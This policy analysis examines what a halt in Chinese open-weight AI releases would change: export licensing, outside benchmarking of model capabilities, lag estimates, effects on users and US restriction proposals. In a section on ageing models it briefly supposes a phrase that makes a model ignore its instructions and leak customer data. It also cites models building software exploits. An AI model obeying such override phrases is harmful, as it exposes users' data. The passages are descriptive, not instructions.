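No fixed waiting time separates a delay from a halt, but the releases since July give a rough standard. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro all became downloadable within about two weeks of their launch or announcement. A flagship that was still closed after two months would be well outside that pattern, and three such flagships from different companies would be hard to explain as chance. In July, Gradient Flow expected the first real signal to come from how the major labs released their next models, and considered an overnight ban less likely.

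### The false alarm of October 2026

A legal text set off the alarm in October, while releases were continuing as usual. The commerce ministry (商务部) posted its notice about the export catalogue at about 4 p.m. on Friday 16 October. The main text exempts technology that is already public but does not mention automatic licences for new open releases. Someone who read only that page could reasonably have concluded that existing models were exempt and future ones were not.

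Posts on social media went further and said there would be no more large Chinese open models. Other people corrected them by pointing out that the ministry had promised automatic licences in its answers to reporters, which Xinhua had carried within minutes of the notice.

The worry lasted about another week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. It also said AI companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). People abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration did not open foreign markets to it for the first time (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). By 5 November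 the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were public.

The people who raised the alarm mistook a draft licensing rule for a ban. Those who corrected them were right about the text, but the draft still mattered. As Catherine Thorbecke's column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted, Beijing was not shutting off the supply of models, but it was making clear that it could.

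That power would make a later halt weaker evidence of a secret project. If the draft becomes law, officials can stop all the large releases by refusing licences, so a halt without a secret project is more likely than it was. Suppose the probability of such a halt in the example rose from 10% to 30%, while the probability of a halt with a project stayed at 50%. An industry-wide halt would then raise the chance of a project from 10% to only about 16%, compared with 36% before.

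### What outsiders measure with published weights

A halt would also change how much outsiders know about Chinese AI. A tester who has the weights can run a model on private machines, choose the settings, and use questions the developer has never seen.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026, running it on Nvidia chips in the cloud with the settings DeepSeek recommended (CAISI, 2026). The testers first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly. They then ran nine benchmarks in five fields, including hacking and mathematics. They had committed to the list in advance so that they could not pick tests to suit a conclusion.

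CAISI combined the results using a method from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, as if they were students and exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the method puts GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task at about twelve times V4-Pro's.

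CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about as good as GPT-5, a model then eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures showed it matching American models that were only two months old. A large part of the difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot train their models on it.

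Brand and Lambert disputed the eight-month estimate, attributing the large gap to three of the nine benchmarks, including PortBench and a hacking test. CAISI had run only part of the hacking test on V4-Pro and estimated the rest. Using a similar statistical method, an index from the research group Epoch AI has put the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1. Brand and Lambert also objected that both measurements run the models in simple software, although developers train them to work inside much better coding tools. Brand thinks the gap is smaller than Lambert does.

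Even with the weights available to everyone, estimates of the lag ranged from two months to eight. But critics who doubt CAISI's figure can download V4-Pro and test it with the tools they prefer. Direct measurement can also be quick. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished assessing it on 8 July. CAISI found that the model's general abilities were similar to those of an American model from December 2025, and its hacking abilities to those of one from February 2026.

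Testers can learn less about a model when they don't have its weights, as happened with Kimi K3. TechInformed reports that British and American evaluators ran only a selection of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and that their overall estimate had a wider margin of error because it relied on a single benchmark. Britain's AISI planned to run its usual tests on K3 once the weights were released.

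### Whether uncertainty would feed fear of a hidden lead

A halt in releases would give observers less to measure, which would widen the range of plausible estimates in both directions but would not by itself make China look stronger. Suppose American analysts think Chinese models are six months behind, give or take two months. If the margin grew to eight months after a halt, their best guess would still be six months behind, but the range would run from fourteen months behind to two months ahead. An official who plans for the average would change nothing, but one who plans for the worst plausible case would now have to prepare for a Chinese lead.

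If Chinese labs stopped releasing models, a claim that China had a hidden lead in AI would be hard to disprove and useful to a company seeking subsidies or lighter regulation. In the late 1950s, many American politicians similarly believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. They could not count the missiles, and those who wanted a larger defence budget had an incentive to assume a high number.

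Economic models of AI races give some support to this worry. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies develop a technology that could cause a shared disaster. If the danger is large compared with the profits, each would prefer to stop, but only if its rivals stop too. When the companies cannot properly observe whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that another will give up first. By this reasoning, a halt in Chinese releases would make mutual restraint harder. Published weights are of limited help, though, because they show what a company had finished some time ago, and it may be training something much stronger. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), competing AI companies likewise see each other's internal progress only after a delay.

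Other models give the opposite result. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) agrees with earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues that a race is safest when competitors have no information about capabilities. It is also often safer for each competitor to know only its own strength than for all of them to know everyone's, because rivals who can see that they are almost level have the most to gain by cutting corners on safety. The exception is a race with little enmity, where competitors do not much mind losing to each other, but the United States and China are not in that kind of race. On this view, a halt might make the race slightly safer. However, these models assume that competitors calculate sensibly from what they know, which may be too optimistic for a government that fears it has fallen behind.

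*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies silence more directly. In Ding's model, a laboratory that has found a dangerous ability in its own AI system decides whether to warn the public, and a rival then decides whether to speed up its research. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more if the rival speeds up, so it stays silent more often. Silence could therefore hide a lead. Yet the rival does not speed up after silence, because laboratories with nothing to report are also silent and Ding assumes that the rival would not speed up without news. A warning may lead the rival to speed up, because an advanced laboratory is more likely to have found something dangerous.

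A halt in China would be more noticeable than the silence in Ding's model, because the companies have published one flagship after another and people would see them stop. But Ding's result is a reminder that releases can alarm rivals as well. Brookings notes that Kimi K3 surprised many people in Washington, who had thought China was further behind. If Moonshot had kept K3 secret, they might have gone on thinking so. A halt could therefore make some officials complacent and others too fearful, depending on what they thought before.

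### What outsiders could still learn

Outsiders would still have several sources of information after a halt, including API access. As long as Chinese companies sold that access abroad, outsiders could test their models. The tests of Kimi K3 before its weights came out were incomplete but good enough to rank it against its main rivals. Even a rough test of this kind would considerably narrow a wide range of estimates of what Chinese models can do.

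Testing a model through an API exposes private test questions to the company, which could train its next model on them. The tester also cannot be sure which model is answering or whether the provider has added filters. A state project could also keep its best model off the API. Tests of the models on sale would then show only a minimum for what China can do, as tests of published weights already do.

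Companies might still publish technical reports and benchmark scores after a halt in releases. But they choose which results to report, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro looked six months closer to the frontier in the company's own figures than in CAISI's. If outsiders had to rely more on companies' own figures, they would tend to overestimate Chinese models, which would add to the fear of a hidden lead.

Governments also have intelligence services. Satellite photographs ended the missile scare in the early 1960s by showing that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. An AI model is much harder to photograph, but a large project needs buildings, electricity, chips and hundreds of skilled people, some of whom will disclose information, as the leaks about the export talks showed. American agencies may well know more about Chinese laboratories than they publish. If releases stopped, independent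 researchers and governments without such agencies would have to trust what the American agencies told them, whereas today they can download the models and test them.

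## What a halt would change for people who use the models

If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, people who use their models would notice nothing at first. Downloaded models would run as before, and cloud companies outside China could keep serving Kimi K3.1 Pro from their own machines. Users would lose out later, as closed models improved and no better Kimi weights were released. How much they lost would depend mostly on how quickly developers elsewhere published open-weight models of similar quality.

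### What users would keep

Most licences would continue to apply. The MIT License, which covers DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash, has no expiry date, and China's draft export rules exempt technology that is already public.

Some of the newer licences offer less security. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China (2026) notes that they require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A start-up that grew large enough to need such an agreement after a halt would still need the developer's consent, and a state that had taken over the developer could refuse it.

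### How an ageing model loses value

A model does not wear out, so a delivery company that uses Qwen to sort customer complaints would get the same quality of sorting two years after a halt. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which a task becomes far cheaper once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. After a halt, users would keep the savings on today's tasks but wait longer for savings on new ones.

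The model's training data would also go out of date. A coding model trained in 2026 would keep writing code for the 2026 version of a software library even after the library had changed. Users can give the model current documentation or connect it to a search engine, but longer inputs take more computing power, and the model may still write outdated code.

Security flaws would be harder to deal with. If researchers discovered a phrase that made Kimi K3.1 Pro ignore its instructions and reveal a customer's data, Moonshot would normally try to train the weakness out of the next version. Without a next version, each user would have to add a filter or fine-tune their own copy. A large company could manage that, but a small one might never hear of the problem.

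### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the date each open model's weights became public with the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The scores come from an index that the evaluator Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
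|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

A model's lag grows by a day each day after its release. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

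Other estimates are slightly higher. Epoch AI found in May that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete.

For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months, about twice Raschka's overall figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI published its estimate before that model's weights were released. The House committees consider even a six-month estimate too reassuring. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well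 as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier.

### A worked estimate of the loss

Suppose that Chinese releases had stopped on 3 December, that Chinese developers would otherwise have stayed 93 days behind the closed frontier, and that American open models stay 177 days behind it. Kimi K3.1 Pro would start 93 days behind and fall one day further behind each day. American open models would catch up with it after 84 days, and the best open model would then stay 177 days behind the frontier.

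Users would lose nothing on the first day of the halt. After six weeks, the best open model would be 135 days behind instead of 93. From late February 2027, it would be about six months behind instead of three, and the added lag would stay at 84 days however long the halt lasted.

In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can handle doubled about every 5.5 months. At that rate, the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the best open one if the lag is three months (slightly more than those 84 days), and about 2.1 times as long if it is six.

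The estimate assumes that American developers keep their present pace, and there is little evidence for that pace. Ergo was two days old when Raschka made the comparison, while Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been out for 29 days. Comparing the lags at release instead gives a difference of 111 days, so the loss would be nearer four months than three. New models also arrive at intervals, so the lag can grow between releases. If no developer outside China published anything better than Kimi K3.1 Pro for six months, the best open model would be nine months behind by then.

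A halt would also affect other open developers, because many large American open models are adaptations of Chinese ones. A developer that fine-tunes Kimi would need a new base model, while one that trains from scratch could carry on. If Chinese companies also stopped publishing their technical reports, even developers who train from scratch would lose useful ideas.

Chinese developers might also have slowed down without a halt, in which case users would lose less from it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced defences against distillation in October. Anthropic said these cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%. The House committees argue that much of China's apparent progress depends on such extraction. If they are right, Chinese models may soon fall further behind even without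 a halt.

The same calculation is not possible for hacking, because none of these estimates gives a separate lag for American open models.

### Alternative suppliers

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, on 1 December. The release surprised observers because the company had closed its AGI laboratory in July. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) calls Ergo the best American open-weight model in a while and recalls Amazon's chief executive telling investors that customers want a good open model and worry about long-term dependence on China.

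Three other American companies had released open models that autumn. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small, the previous American leader, performs about as well as GLM-5.3. Reflection AI's first model, Beam, is designed for programming and agents and has 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion at a time. Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super on the same day as Ergo.

Amazon and Nvidia have a commercial reason to continue. Both make AI chips, and Amazon also rents out computing power, so they earn money when people run models, whoever developed them. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection. But Ergo's licence requires some users to share revenue with Amazon, and Lambert says it is unclear whether such arrangements pay enough to last. On 20 November, the House committees concluded that the United States had no open-weight model competitive on both price and performance.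 Ergo has narrowed the performance gap, but it had been out for only a few days by early December.

### Who would lose most

A Straits Times columnist thinks losing Chinese open models could hurt start-ups and research institutions worldwide even more than China's own AI industry. Start-ups depend on these models partly because of price. *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites an OpenRouter analyst who found Chinese models 60 to 80% cheaper than leading American ones. Chinese open models made up more than 30% of American companies' weekly use of OpenRouter from February to July, peaking at 46%.

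The newspaper also quotes Sohail Doshi, founder of the start-up Particle, who warned that restricting access would cause "hundreds of U.S. companies to go bankrupt instantly". That is very unlikely after a Chinese halt, because the companies could keep running the models they had. A start-up that uses an open model for a fixed job, such as answering routine questions, would lose little for a year or more. A company that competes directly with Anthropic or OpenAI, such as Cursor, which built a coding model partly on Kimi, needs a better base model every few months.

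Governments that build national models on Qwen, as Singapore does, would need another base for the next version and have to repeat their training and safety tests. They might also struggle to find one that handles their languages equally well, since a developer serving American businesses has little reason to put much Burmese or Khmer in its training data. Switzerland has avoided this dependence through a public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Few governments have the machines or staff to do the same.

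Researchers who study how models work need the weights because an API normally returns only the model's answers. With the weights, they can record the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, change some of them and see how the answer changes. Many such experiments work on an old model, and it helps if every laboratory studies the same one. Researchers would lose more when studying behaviour that only newer models show. They could use Ergo and its successors if the licences allowed it, but they could no longer check whether models from Chinese companies behave differently.

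### Who might gain

Amazon, Nvidia and other open developers would gain customers who wanted a newer model than the last Kimi. Closed providers would face less pressure to keep prices low. OpenAI cut the prices of two models on 30 July, one by as much as 80%. Science and Technology Daily attributes the cuts to Chinese competition. If that is right, a halt could raise prices even for people who have never used a Chinese model. The providers might not profit much, however. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that higher prices could limit adoption and squeeze the leading laboratories' margins.

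A halt might give people who defend computer systems more time to prepare for new kinds of attack. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that they have less time as the gap between open and closed models shrinks. The benefit would last only until other open developers caught up, and attackers would keep the models they already had. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese open-source tool that used a DeepSeek model, according to press reports cited by the House committees.

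An old model can also remain dangerous as the software around it changes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Attackers could try the same in 2028 with fixes that nobody has written yet. Defenders who rely on open models would meanwhile have to work with ageing ones, unless another developer published something better.

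### American proposals to cut off access

Users could also lose access through decisions in Washington. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, Trump administration officials considered procurement limits and security warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. According to the article, a listing would block American access to their technology, but this seems doubtful because the list mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company. Z.ai is already on the list, and the American company Hugging Face still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July.

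On 21 July, SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported a further threat, that of US sanctions on the companies that make the models. The Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, then asked the White House and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, not to restrict access to Chinese open-weight models.

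Larger companies published their own letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), on 24 July. It acknowledges that open weights carry risks but argues against "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia's copy has 25 signatories, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Anthropic had not signed when Axios reported on the letter. The letter does not mention China, so it shows broad support for open weights in general but not necessarily for Chinese ones.

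On 30 July, Senator Tom Cotton urged Lutnick to bar every company that does business with the US government from using Chinese open models. The next day, the two House committees wrote to the delivery company DoorDash about its use of them. In *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the chairmen acknowledge that American companies may choose these models because they are capable, cost less and can be customised more.

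Some commentators looked for a middle course. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposed mandatory safety testing for all models, wherever they come from. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argued that neither a ban nor ignoring the risks would serve American interests.

Congress has since focused on promoting American models and restricting government use of Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. On 1 October, two representatives introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, with a few exceptions. The Senate's draft defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department and names ten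 Chinese developers. By mid-October, neither restriction had become law and there was still no general ban.

The House committees' report of 20 November made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Most private companies could therefore keep using the models even if Congress adopted all of these recommendations.

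An American restriction could disrupt the organisations it covered more than a Chinese halt would, because it would also apply to models they already had. The FIREWALL Act would require agencies to remove Chinese models from their existing systems, and a software company that had built its product on Qwen could no longer sell it to them. The Senate's version also covers models derived from Chinese ones through fine-tuning or distillation, so the ban could apply to an American open model if its developer had trained it substantially on Kimi's answers.
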